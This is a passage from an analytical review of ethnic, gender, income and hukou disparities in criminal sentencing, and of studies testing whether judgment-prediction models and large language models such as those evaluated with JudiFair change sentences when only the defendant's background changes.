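Defendants with higher incomes received shorter prison terms. Women received 24 days less than men, a difference of 8.7 percent. Defendants with a foreign background served 15 days more on average, but this gap was no longer significant with controls. Each year of age added almost a day to the term, whereas older defendants in LEEC received shorter terms. A curve that rose and then fell with age fit the Norwegian data better than a straight line. A straight line fitted to such a pattern can slope either way, depending on the ages in the sample.

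The journalists also concluded that older judges are particularly harsh towards defendants with a migration background. Each year of a judge's age added 2.8 days for defendants with a foreign background and 0.8 days for the others. However, the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the evidence does not adequately support the conclusion.

### Unrecorded differences between cases

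A sentencing gap can appear without unequal treatment if the analysis omits a circumstance that is more common in one group. In a simple case, the false gap equals the effect of that circumstance multiplied by the difference in how often it occurs. Suppose personal mitigation, such as remorse, lowers the chance of custody by 30 percentage points, and judges find it for 50 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of minority defendants. Omitting it creates a gap of 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 percentage points, which is almost as large as the English gap for drug offences.

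In English sentencing data, Pina-Sánchez and colleagues found that most circumstances in the guidelines are about equally common across ethnic groups, but personal mitigation appears more often for white offenders. Omitting it makes the estimated ethnic gap in sentencing too large, because part of that gap reflects the difference in mitigation, although they conclude that the omission made their estimate too small. Controlling for mitigation would create another problem, because judges decide who has shown remorse and may recognize it less readily in some groups.

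Researchers can calculate how strong a missing circumstance would have to be to explain a gap completely. One measure, the E-value, starts from the risk ratio (RR), the probability of custody in one group divided by the probability in the other:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the English drug cases, the risk ratio is about 1.11 and the E-value is 1.45. To explain the disparity, a single missing circumstance would have to make custody 45 percent more likely and also be 45 percent more common among minority offenders. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues consider the first condition likely and the second much less likely. Several weaker circumstances together could still explain the disparity.

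Lighthouse Reports used repeat offending as a benchmark for how much an unrecorded circumstance could change its results, because it was the recorded circumstance most closely related to both income and gender. An unrecorded circumstance of similar strength would not reduce the income or gender effect to zero, but it would make the gender effect statistically insignificant.

The journalists then looked at drug-driving, where laboratories can express the amount of a drug as an equivalent blood alcohol level. Prison sentences in the lowest income group were twice as long, on average, as those in the highest. Yet nearly the same share of each group was above 1.2, the level at which the law recommends an unconditional prison sentence. Income still predicted sentence length after controlling for the equivalent alcohol level and the type of drug, which makes differences in seriousness a less likely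 explanation. But income may also reflect a person's past, since someone who recently spent months in prison would have earned less.

### Decisions made before sentencing

Courts sentence only people whom police and prosecutors bring before them. Made in China Journal's *Migrants, Mass Arrest, and Resistance in Contemporary China* reports that in 2010 the city of Ningbo had 368 arrests per 100,000 migrants, 7.36 times the rate for locals. In China, an arrest is a formal decision that normally keeps a suspect in custody before trial. National standards required arrest when a suspect had "no fixed residence" and did not qualify for bail. A Shanghai prosecutor told Ma Tian, who wrote the article, that officials linked this condition to having a non-local hukou (household registration).

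Such selection can conceal unequal treatment in court. If police pursue migrants for petty thefts that they would ignore if a local committed them, the migrants' cases will be milder on average. If both groups then received equal sentences on average, judges would be punishing migrants more harshly for the same conduct. Charging decisions have a similar effect. If prosecutors charge a migrant with robbery and a local with theft for the same act, a regression that controls for the charge treats them as having committed different crimes.

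Pretrial detention is an especially problematic control because it can itself depend on a defendant's background. Lin, Ma and Gu's *The Predictors of Pre-Conviction Decisions in China* (2019) found, in court data from one city, that a defendant's gender, age and employment status influenced both the severity of pretrial measures and the time in custody. The invented figures below show what can happen when prosecutors detain migrants more readily for identical thefts.

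| | Locals | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Detained before trial, sentenced to 10 months | 40 | 80 |
| Not detained, sentenced to 6 months | 60 | 20 |
| Average sentence | 7.6 months | 9.2 months |

Migrants receive sentences 1.6 months longer than locals on average. A regression that controls for detention would show no gap, because detained migrants and detained locals receive the same sentence. But leaving detention out would be a mistake if more migrants were detained because they had committed more serious thefts. Prior convictions raise the same problem, since heavier policing gives a person a longer record for the same behaviour.

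### Discrimination, public order or different cases?

Concern that migrants will flee could explain why courts imprison them more often. An offender with a suspended sentence stays in the community, so a judge who expects a migrant to leave the city may prefer prison. That concern doesn't explain the longer terms that Wang and Hu found, because a longer term doesn't stop an offender from absconding before the sentence begins.

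Concern about social stability fits more of the Chinese findings. It would explain why the penalty for migrants grows where there are more of them, and why Peng and Tanaka found a larger ethnic gap at times of Uyghur separatist activity. Differences between cases could explain these results only if they followed the same pattern. But a judge who lengthens a sentence because of a group's reputation for disorder is still treating people differently because of their group, so concern about stability may be a motive for discrimination rather than an alternative explanation.

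Differences between cases and courts could explain the sentencing gap for foreign defendants in Norway and much of the ethnic gap in China. Yan and Lao's experiment is the clearest evidence that judges treat defendants unequally, but it concerns gender, not ethnicity or hukou. Less directly, Peng and Tanaka found that the ethnic gap shrank significantly after China introduced mandatory sentencing guidelines, which suggests that judges' discretion had produced part of it. But the gap could also have narrowed because guidelines leave judges less room to respond to real differences between cases that the data omit.

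## Do models trained on past judgments repeat the differences?

A sentencing model is trained to match past sentences as closely as possible, so if judges gave one group longer sentences for the same offence, training pushes the model to predict longer sentences for that group too.

Suppose judges sentence locals to 8 months for a certain theft and migrants to 11, and 30 percent of defendants are migrants. A common way to score a model is the mean squared error, the average of (actual term − predicted term)². The table compares three models.

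| Model | Prediction for locals | Prediction for migrants | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats migrants like locals | 8 months | 8 months | 2.70 |
| Predicts the overall average | 8.9 months | 8.9 months | 1.89 |
| Adds the penalty | 8 months | 11 months | 0 |

The model that treats migrants like locals has the worst score. Real sentences also vary for other reasons, but random variation adds the same amount to all three errors, so their order stays the same. The expected error for each group is the variance of its sentences plus (average sentence − prediction)². This is smallest when the prediction equals the group's average sentence, including any penalty.

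A model can learn the penalty against migrants only if its inputs help it tell migrants from locals, as case descriptions often do. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) found that neural networks relied substantially on legally irrelevant text and on information about nationality that the law forbids as a ground for decision.

### Repeating a gap, enlarging it and predicting less accurately

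A model repeats the gap in this example if it predicts 8 and 11 months, and enlarges it if it predicts 8 and 13. It can also be less accurate for one group without being harsher. If its predictions miss by one month for locals and by four for migrants, and are too long as often as they are too short, the errors cancel out across migrants as a group, but each migrant gets a less reliable prediction. Comparing accuracy between groups can reveal this problem but not a repeated gap, because a model that copies the judges' sentences exactly is perfectly accurate for everyone.

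A model can enlarge a difference between groups if it reports only the most likely outcome. Suppose courts imprison 45 percent of locals and 55 percent of migrants for some offence, and the model's only input is whether the defendant is a local or a migrant. It will be most accurate if it predicts prison for every migrant and no local, which turns a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100.

*Identifying biases in legal data* (Sargent and Weber, 2021) may provide an example. It describes models trained on data from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, to imitate a "typical" judge in theft and drug cases. The models' seven inputs included the defendant's age, the charge, the judge and the arresting agency, but not race or gender. In the records for both offences combined, the share of defendants whose charges were reduced ranged only from 48 percent for Black men to 52 percent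 for white women. In theft cases, the models' predictions differed between demographic groups by 12 or 14 percentage points, depending on the type of model.

This is weak evidence that models enlarge existing differences, because the 12-point gap was unstable. It fell to 4 points when Sargent and Weber balanced the training data so that half the theft cases had a reduced charge. Before balancing, 51 percent already had one, so only about 200 of 12,862 cases were removed. When outcomes are split this evenly, a small change in the data can flip many predictions.

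Sargent and Weber also trained models under fairness constraints. In drug cases, requiring the model to predict charge reductions at equal rates across groups cut the gap in those rates from 6.8 points to 0.2. However, it widened the gap in the share of actual reductions that the model predicted correctly from 1.4 points to 9.1. They did not measure how much the constraints reduced accuracy.

### Comparing models trained on different groups

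To find out whether courts in two regions sentence differently, one could ask judges from both to decide the same cases. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, replaced the judges with models. Their measure, the legal inconsistency coefficient or LInCo, works as follows when the groups are men and women:

1. Match cases in CAIL2018, the Chinese competition dataset, to the original judgments online to find each defendant's gender. Make the two groups equal in size and set aside 20 percent of each for testing.
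2. Train one model on the men's cases and another on the women's. Each learns to predict the prison term from the facts by minimising (log actual term − log predicted term)², which penalises errors in proportion to the sentence.
3. Have both models predict a term for every test case, whatever the defendant's gender.
4. Standardise each prediction by subtracting the average actual term in the test group and dividing by the standard deviation of those terms.
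5. Calculate the standard deviation of the models' standardised predictions for each case, then average the results over all test cases.

If the models predict 8 and 11 months for the same case, and actual terms have a standard deviation of 10 months, the standardised predictions differ by 0.3. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so this case contributes 0.15. A coefficient of 0 means the models always agree. The coefficient doesn't show which group's model predicts longer terms.

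Wang and colleagues tested LInCo by giving several artificial groups the same cases and multiplying each group's sentences by a different factor. LInCo rose almost in proportion to the differences between the factors, with correlations above 0.94. It stayed above zero even when the groups had identical sentences, because imperfect models disagree by chance.

They then compared seven Chinese regions with each other, and men with women, for nine crimes. For five of the crimes, they also split the cases from a single region into seven random groups. They mention race as a possible grouping but give no results for ethnicity.

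| Crime | Seven regions | Seven random groups | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Possession of illegal drugs | 0.541 | – | 0.258 |
| Intentional injury | 0.274 | – | 0.163 |
| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |
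| Disrupting public service | 0.725 | – | 0.353 |
| Providing venues for drug users | 0.870 | – | 0.338 |

The random groups show how much disagreement arises without any regional difference. That amount is most of the regional score for fraud, but less than a quarter of it for traffic offences and for picking quarrels (a broad public-order offence), so region probably matters for the last two.

Wang and colleagues conclude that gender inconsistency is much smaller than regional inconsistency. Part of that difference arises because the regional score compares seven models and the gender score compares two. If all the models were equally noisy and otherwise identical, seven would produce a score about 1.6 times as high as two would. The regional scores in the table are 1.7 to 2.7 times the gender scores.

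The same ratio gives a rough estimate of the expected noise in the gender comparison. Dividing the random-group scores by 1.6 gives about 0.23 for fraud and 0.19 for drug trafficking. Both are slightly higher than the actual gender scores, which may therefore be only noise. For traffic offences, the expected noise is 0.08, well below the gender score of 0.251. The estimate assumes that the two experiments had training sets of similar size. A high score could also arise if men and women commit different kinds of offence under the same charge, since each model would then be predicting unfamiliar cases.

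Scores were generally lower for more serious crimes, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that judges may be more careful in those cases. Step 4 may also explain the pattern. When nearly everyone receives a short sentence, the standard deviation is small, so a one-month disagreement adds more to the score.

The researchers also tried to make the regional models agree. One method trained the part of the model that processes the text on all seven regions together, and only the final layer separately for each region. With the DGN model, this cut the score for theft from 0.376 to 0.056 and the average error from 6.7 months to 5.2, probably because the shared part learned from more cases. A second method also trained the shared part to leave out information about the region. It cut the score to 0.128 but raised the error to 7.4 months, which is expected when courts in different regions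 really do sentence differently.

Agreement between the models is a limited kind of fairness. If every region added three months to migrants' sentences, all seven models could learn that penalty and still score close to zero for disagreement.

### Accuracy by gender and region

In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) used about 100,000 of the cases that Wang and colleagues had labelled, but asked whether one model is equally accurate for every group. They trained it on 80,000 cases from 2013 to 2017, tuned it on 12,000 from 2017 and 2018, and tested it on 12,000 from 2018. The model assigned each case to one of six sentence lengths: zero months, up to 12, up to 36, up to 60, up to 120, and more than 120.

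The model's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives each class equal weight, was 60.3 for men and 60.1 for women, although women made up only 8 percent of the training cases. Scores varied more by region, from 66.8 in Beijing to 56.4 in Sichuan. The amount of training data doesn't explain this variation well, since Zhejiang supplied 5 percent of the cases and scored 58.8, higher than Sichuan, which supplied 14 percent.

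The model could have copied a gender penalty from judges and still have similar scores for men and women. The wide classes can also hide a penalty. Three extra months would raise a sentence from 8 to 11 months without changing its class, but would move an 11-month sentence into the next class.

Chalkidis and colleagues tried five training methods meant to help the groups with the least accurate predictions. The table gives the average score across groups and the lowest group score.

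| Training method | Gender: average | Gender: worst | Region: average | Region: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.2 | 60.1 | 59.3 | 56.4 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 59.4 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| More weight on groups with larger errors (Group DRO) | 59.2 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Penalty for unequal errors (V-REx) | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 54.4 |
| Penalty for patterns that vary by group (IRM) | 56.4 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 54.9 |
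| Training the model to hide the group (adversarial removal) | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.5 | 50.8 |

Every method lowered both the average and the worst score. Adversarial removal narrowed the spread between regions, but only by making predictions worse overall. Chalkidis and colleagues note that these methods had worked in controlled experiments. But real court data have groups and sentence classes of very different sizes, and both change over time.

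### Changing a defendant's details

A counterfactual test is a more direct check. Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Measures of Machine Learning Models in Judicial Penalty Prediction*, ran one on seven models with the CAIL2018 data. They made two altered copies of the test cases, one with sensitive attributes removed and one with random values in their place, but did not name the attributes. Their fairness deviation is:

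FD = [(E₁ − E₀)² + (E₂ − E₀)²] / 2

E₀ is a model's average error on the original cases, and E₁ and E₂ are its errors on the two altered copies. The error for one case is the absolute difference between log(predicted term + 1) and log(actual term + 1).

| Model | Fairness deviation |
|---|---|
| Text-CNN | 0.00052197 |
| ResNet | 0.00030039 |
| CNN | 0.00028752 |
| Attention-CNN | 0.00017000 |
| SVC | 0.00000862 |
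| LinearSVC | 0.00000090 |
| Random forest | 0.00000010 |

The first four are deep neural networks and the rest are older, simpler methods. Li and colleagues conclude that the deep networks were more accurate but less fair, and recommend Attention-CNN and ResNet as a compromise.

The measure is a poor guide to unequal treatment because it compares errors rather than predicted sentences. Suppose the judge gave 10 months, and changing the defendant's ethnicity moves the prediction from 8 months to 12.4. Both predictions have the same error on this logarithmic scale, so the change adds nothing to the fairness deviation. A useless model that predicted 12 months for everyone would also have a deviation of zero. This may partly explain why the less accurate methods did so well.

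Li and colleagues also found that the models' errors were slightly smaller on the altered cases than on the originals. If the models had learned a real penalty from the judgments, hiding or randomising the attribute should have made their predictions worse. So the models' reliance on these words looks more like noise than an accurate copy of judges' behaviour.

*Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much bail predictions changed when Hindu and Muslim names were swapped. The researchers trained a decision tree on 10,000 Hindi-language cases from Uttar Pradesh, giving it only five keywords and two crime categories for each case. When a keyword was a Hindu or Muslim name, they replaced it with a name from the other community. The predicted probability of a bail refusal differed by 0.237 overall, or about 24 percentage points. The difference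 was 0.48 for theft, 0.38 for dowry cases, 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs.

The direction of the bias is less clear. In 11 murder cases where the model had predicted a refusal of bail, Hindu replacement names changed the prediction to bail 69 times and Muslim names 53 times. In three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to a refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. Girhepuje and colleagues see a bias against Muslims in the first set and against Hindus in the second. But Hindu names changed the prediction more often in both sets, which could also happen if the researchers had tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones.

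They caution that their results do not show bias among Indian judges. For example, the keywords for one case include "Mohammad" and the Hindi word for cow slaughter, and the court refused bail. If courts often refuse bail for that offence and most of the accused are Muslim, a model could link Muslim names with refusal even if judges treated everyone charged with it alike. With only seven words as input, the model has little other information to correct the mistake.

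The American model in *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, November 2026) had much more information about each case: clerks' notes, charges, earlier cases and the defendant's race, gender and age. It was trained on 2,533 criminal cases from one city to estimate the probability of 20 outcomes at the next hearing, including release without bail and a jail sentence. Changing the number of earlier cases shifted the probabilities by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race.

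The effect on a single decision can be larger than these averages. If the whole effect of race fell on one of the 20 outcomes, that outcome's probability would change by 1.8 percentage points. The model predicted that Black defendants were more likely to have a judge find probable cause, meaning enough evidence for the case to continue. The test left the clerks' notes and criminal record unchanged, so it did not measure any racial differences already in them. Rosen and Culotta did not compare error rates between groups.

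### What newer sentencing models are tested for

The Chinese results from 2021 and 2022 come from models that are now obsolete. Recent systems can look up the law before they predict a sentence. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. Better legal research may reduce errors, but part of the agent's training reward still depends on matching the article, charge and prison term in the real judgment.

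Some new models also include a component for influences that the law does not list. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) combines a formula based on sentencing rules with a neural network meant to capture factors missing from the guidelines. The paper justifies the model by its accuracy for intentional injury. If the network's inputs carried information about a defendant's background, the network would be the part of the model that learned a penalty for that background.

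When a model uses only legal factors, even a substantial penalty can go undetected in its random error. Jin and colleagues calculated that the random error in their injury formula would keep any model from exceeding 83.6 percent accuracy for minor injuries, even with 82 features that legal professionals had judged relevant. The error had a variance of 11.7, or a standard deviation of about 3.4 months. A three-month penalty for 30 percent of defendants would account for only 1.89 of that variance, about a sixth.

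*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) deals with a different bias, case descriptions slanted towards guilt, which can affect defendants of any background. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) compared groups in European human rights cases in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They penalised a language model during training for associations linked to social stereotypes, but found no reduction in the differences by applicants' gender or ethnicity. No published test of a recent Chinese sentencing model appears to give separate results by ethnicity or hukou (household registration).

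## Do large language models change a sentence when only the defendant's background changes?

A general-purpose large language model can propose a prison term without being trained specifically for sentencing. Developers train it on a mixture of text that may include court judgments, then adjust its behaviour with further training. If it links a defendant's background to a longer term, the link could come from past judgments or from stereotypes elsewhere in the text. Later training meant to counter stereotypes could have the opposite effect. A counterfactual test can measure the combined effect of these causes but cannot separate them.

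The largest test of this kind uses JudiFair, a dataset that Hu and colleagues built from 1,100 Chinese judgments. They chose 65 circumstances, called labels, that should not affect the sentence, and gave most of them two to four values. The 65 labels have 161 values in total, so the 1,100 judgments yield 177,100 case descriptions. Twenty-five labels concern the defendant, the victim or the crime, and the other 40 concern the procedure and its participants, such as the judge, the prosecutor and the defender. The researchers drew many labels from LEEC, an annotated dataset of Chinese judgments, and added others that judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation.

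### One case in two versions

Suppose the case is Wang's theft. The prompt gives the model the role of a judge, with the instruction to treat as absent any sentencing factor the case does not mention, such as voluntary surrender or remorse. It also gives the legal limits of 15 years for one crime and 25 for several combined. The facts follow, with one inserted sentence that gives Wang's hukou (household registration) as either local or in another province.

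The model must return the crime, whether the defendant is guilty, the type of sentence and its length in months, without any explanation. Hu and colleagues then compare the answers in three ways. The table applies their measures to three invented cases.

| Case | Judge's sentence | Model, local defendant | Model, defendant from another province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's theft | 8 months | 10 months | 11 months |
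| A fraud | 48 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| A robbery | 132 months | 120 months | 126 months |

Inconsistency is the share of judgments that change. Here it is two out of three, or 67 percent. The direction of the change doesn't matter, so a model that added a month in half the cases and removed one in the other half would be 100 percent inconsistent without favouring either group.

Hu and colleagues estimate bias, a consistent shift in one direction, with this regression:

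log(predicted term) = γ + α × (altered value) + document effect + random error

The altered value is 1 for the version with the other province and 0 for the local version. The document effect is a separate constant for each judgment, which absorbs everything its versions share, including the seriousness of the crime. This is the main advantage over studies of human judges, where an unrecorded difference between cases could explain a gap. In the example, the logarithm of the term rises by 0.095 for the theft, 0 for the fraud and 0.049 for the robbery. The average, α, is 0.048, so defendants from another province receive terms about 4.9 percent longer.

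Hu and colleagues' last measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, uses the same regression but replaces the term with the model's error, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual sentence. In the example, the error rises from 2 months to 3 for the theft, stays at 12 for the fraud and falls from 12 to 6 for the robbery. So although the model is harsher towards outsiders, its error is 1.7 months smaller for them on average.

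### Results by attribute

The researchers ran 15 models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. The median model changed its answer in 17 percent of judgments when one label changed. The figure ranged from 7.5 percent for GLM-4 Flash to 59 percent for LFM 40B. At a temperature of 1, which allows more randomness, the median rose to 73 percent. Much of that increase is unrelated to the defendant, because a model at this setting often gives different answers to the same prompt.

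The bias results are more informative. The table covers 12 of the models at a temperature of 0 and converts their coefficients to percentages. A result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.1, the threshold Hu and colleagues used, so chance alone would produce about one significant result per row.

| Comparison | Models giving longer terms | Models giving shorter terms | No significant difference |
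|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in another province, against local | 2 (by 1.0 and 1.3%) | 2 (by 1.6 and 2.1%) | 8 |
| Ethnic minority, against Han | 2 (by 1.7 and 3.9%) | 6 (by 5.5 to 13.1%) | 4 |
| Woman, against man | 6 (by 4.2 to 11.4%) | 3 (by 2.8 to 4.4%) | 3 |
| Below high school, against high school or above | 1 (by 1.7%) | 0 | 11 |
| Farmer, against worker | 1 (by 1.1%) | 2 (by 2.0 and 2.8%) | 9 |
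| Unemployed, against worker | 0 | 2 (by 2.9 and 5.0%) | 10 |
| No savings, against savings of a million yuan | 1 (by 8.3%) | 8 (by 1.8 to 12.0%) | 3 |

Wealth has the most consistent effect. Eight of the nine models with a significant result gave shorter terms to defendants without savings. A model might treat poverty as a partial excuse, especially for theft, or treat a rich defendant as more blameworthy.

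The effects of hukou are small, and some lengthen the sentence while others shorten it. The largest would change an 8-month sentence for Wang by about five days. The education result is no more than chance would produce. By contrast, the largest gender effect, 11.4 percent, would add almost a month to an 8-month sentence and nearly 14 months to a ten-year one.

Hu and colleagues' coefficients don't support their statements that models generally treat women more leniently and that a non-local hukou tends to lengthen the sentence. Six of the nine models with a significant gender effect were harsher towards women, and the four significant hukou effects split evenly between longer and shorter sentences. Hu and colleagues also conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, but most of the significant model results go the opposite way from the preliminary regression on LEEC,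 which found shorter terms for women and longer ones for unemployed defendants. The human study of hukou that they cite compared rural migrants with urban defendants, which are different groups from those tested in the models.

The same six models were harsher towards women and more lenient towards minorities, and the two effects were often close in size. Gemini 1.5 Flash added 11.4 percent for women and took off 11.8 percent for minorities. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 11.0 and 10.4 percent. The researchers changed gender and ethnicity in separate prompts, so there is no obvious reason for this match. It may indicate a shared flaw in how they built or coded the data, and the direction of each effect needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

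### How large is a 2 percent effect?

Some of JudiFair's labels, such as the time of the crime, are a useful comparison because nobody would expect prejudice about them. Three of the 12 models gave significantly shorter terms, by 1.5 to 2.7 percent, when the crime took place at 3 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. All four significant hukou effects are between 1.0 and 2.1 percent. A model's response to the words "from another province" may therefore reflect only its usual sensitivity to small changes in wording. The larger effects of gender, ethnicity and wealth are harder to explain this way.

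Other labels had surprisingly strong effects. When the prompt said that the judge had no savings, LFM 7B shortened the sentence by 40 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lengthened it by 12 percent. Chinese judgments don't describe the judge's savings, so a model has little relevant text to learn from and may treat the detail as a hint about the case. Results like these show that irrelevant information can change a model's answer, but they are weak evidence of what would happen with an ordinary court document.

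Some altered facts also conflict with the rest of the case. For example, the judgment might describe a burglary at midnight when the inserted sentence puts it at 9 a.m. For such labels, the prompt tells the model to follow the inserted sentence. Subtler traces of the original facts, such as the name of Wang's home village, may still influence the model and make the measured effect of hukou too small. A separate sentence stating the defendant's ethnicity may influence the model more than one word in a long judgment would, making the measured effect too large.

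### Accuracy and bias

The models were poor at predicting sentences. Their average error was about 65 months, and the averages for individual models ranged from 46 months for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model to 111 months for LFM 40B. The error averaged 219 percent of the real sentence. A prediction that is too short can be off by at most 100 percent, so some predictions must have been several times as long as the real sentence. Hu and colleagues describe the models as generally much harsher than the judges.

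Part of the harshness may come from the prompt. Chinese courts often reduce a sentence because the defendant confessed or compensated the victim. If the description of the facts leaves this out, the model has to predict a sentence without that reduction. But a model that misses the real sentence by more than five years is unsuitable for advising a judge, whatever its biases.

Fourteen of the 15 models were significantly less accurate for some attribute values than for others. Qwen2.5 7B's average error was 10 months larger for women than for men, and about 10 months smaller for minority defendants than for Han ones. When a model's sentences are already too long, making one longer also increases its error, so these accuracy gaps largely reflect the same bias in sentence length and are not additional evidence of unfairness.

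Hu and colleagues also report that more accurate models showed more bias. Across the 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of significantly biased values was −0.70 (p = 0.004). They suggest that as a model learns to predict real judgments, it also learns the biases in them.

There are two reasons to doubt this. First, one model, LFM 40B, had both the largest error and the fewest significant biases. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42 and is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.14). Second, the researchers counted significant results without regard to their size, which makes erratic models look less biased. At the 0.1 threshold, an effect is significant if it is more than about 1.64 times its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose a steady model adds 2 percent for some group with a standard error of 1 percent, and an erratic model adds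 6 percent with a standard error of 5 percent. Only the first result is significant, although the second estimate is three times as large.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, reduced the number of significant biases. But an unpredictable sentence is hardly better for a defendant than a biased one, and the researchers warn that the randomness may merely hide a bias.

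### Is there too much bias to be chance?

With many labels, some results will be significant by chance. Each label has one reference value, such as "male", so 161 values produce 96 comparisons for each model. At a threshold of 0.1, an unbiased model would have about 9.6 significant results. Hu and colleagues calculate the probability of finding at least k of them:

p = Σ C(N, l) × τˡ × (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ˡ, summed from l = k to N

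N is the number of comparisons, τ is the threshold, and C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l of the N comparisons. LFM 40B had 12 significant results, and the probability of 12 or more by chance is 0.25, so this test detects no overall bias in that model. The other 14 models each had between 19 and 39 significant results, and the probability of getting that many by chance is close to zero.

The 96 results aren't fully independent, although the formula assumes they are. Every comparison uses the same 1,100 judgments, and some comparisons also share a reference. For example, if a model happens to give short terms when the prompt calls the defendant heterosexual, both homosexual and bisexual defendants will appear to receive long ones.

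With so many tests, even a weak correlation between the results matters. If the 96 results are independent, the number of significant ones has a standard deviation of 2.9. If their average correlation is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 7. The average model had about 26 significant results, which is 5.5 standard deviations above the expected number if the results are independent, but only 2.3 if they are correlated. Phi-4, with 39, would be well above the expected number either way. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, but the published probabilities overstate the strength of the evidence.

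In a further test, Hu and colleagues combine results across the models, which assumes that the models are independent of each other too. But all of them were tested on the same cases, and several are closely related. The sample includes two sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash, two of Qwen2.5, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

The main regression uses only fixed terms, so a case drops out if changing the defendant's background turns a 15-year term into life imprisonment. In one of several checks, the researchers counted life imprisonment and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate death sentences as 600. In another, they removed cases filed before 2014, when courts published judgments less consistently. Neither check changed the overall pattern.

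Some published figures contain errors, though. Twelve significant results have a reported probability of 0.25 for LFM 40B at a temperature of 0 but 0.029 for Qwen2.5 72B at a temperature of 1, although both should have the same number of comparisons. For Mistral Small 3, the list of accuracy gaps repeats the model's bias coefficients instead of giving values in months. It is safer to recalculate a coefficient from the data before using it.

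### Predicting the charge instead of the sentence

*JUDICIOUS* (Dai and Lin, 2025), a smaller Chinese study, found that changing the defendant's background had almost no effect on which crime models named. For each of 11 charges, the study used five real cases and 45 written by other language models. The researchers added details about the defendant's gender, sexual orientation, age, appearance or wealth, which produced 7,150 altered cases. They did not vary ethnicity, hukou or education.

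Dai and Lin tested six models with between 6 and 13 billion parameters, three of them specialised for law. Most predicted prison terms so poorly that Dai and Lin dropped that task and kept only charge prediction. Their first measure is the share of charges predicted correctly in the altered cases minus the share in the original cases. All but one of the differences were within 4 percentage points, and most were below 2. They call these differences negligible.

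This result is compatible with JudiFair's. The facts of a case usually determine the charge, and a test of charges cannot detect the difference if a model calls Wang's act theft in both versions but gives him 8 months in one and 9 in the other.

Dai and Lin's bias score seems to show a larger problem, but its construction is flawed. They sort each answer into one of four groups: the same charge as the original, a lighter one, a more serious one, or "other". The score is:

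score = (lighter + other − more serious) / all answers

A score near 1 is supposed to indicate a lenient model, and a score near −1 a harsh one. But "other" includes answers with no charge, nonexistent crimes, and charges whose severity the researchers could not compare. If a model names the correct charge in 40 cases out of 100 and gives no usable answer in the remaining 60, it scores 0.60 and appears very lenient.

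This may explain the high scores of Llama2-Chinese, which were between 0.54 and 0.70 for every kind of defendant. It may also explain the one exception in the first measure. When the description said the defendant was attractive, Lawyer-LLaMA's share of correct charges fell by 57 percentage points and its bias score rose to 0.96. The model may have been more lenient toward attractive defendants, but it may equally have failed to name a usable charge when given an elaborate description of the defendant's face.

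The score is also weak because it compares the model's answer with the correct charge rather than with its answer before the researchers added the background. ChatGLM4 scored −0.071 for poor defendants and −0.073 for rich ones. Dai and Lin interpret negative scores as a tendency towards harsher judgments in cases with sensitive details. Here, the model tended slightly towards more serious charges, by almost the same amount for rich and poor defendants.

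### A stolen phone in Poland

*Bias or Justice?* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025) reports another experiment, which measured the sentence directly using one invented crime. In the Polish indictment, the defendant hid a smartphone in a jacket pocket and left the shop without paying. Security staff stopped the defendant about 50 metres from the entrance and recovered the phone undamaged. The researchers varied the defendant's gender, birthplace or education and asked three openly available models for a verdict, using 50 to 100 indictments for each set of conditions.

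| Model | Women: average term | Men: average term | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.58 months | 8.86 months | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.85 months | 6.00 months | 0.182 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.48 months | 4.97 months | 0.669 |

All three models gave women shorter terms, but none of the differences was significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers also compared the lengths of suspended sentences and found a significant difference only for Llama (p = 0.012). If there were no real differences, the six tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 7 percent of the time.

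The differences by birthplace favoured defendants born in the Middle East or Africa. Gemma gave women born there an average of 2.38 months, compared with 4.49 months for women born in Warsaw. Llama gave men and women born abroad shorter suspended sentences. Struniawski and colleagues write that such disparities agree with the legal literature, but the research they cite on ethnicity reports harsher treatment of minority defendants. The models' leniency could be a side effect of training against prejudice, but the experiment did not test this.

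The birthplace results for Mixtral are unreliable. They are nearly identical to Llama's in every row, and men born in Warsaw received an average of 6.00 months, compared with 8.86 for men in the gender experiment. The researchers probably copied one model's results into the other's table.

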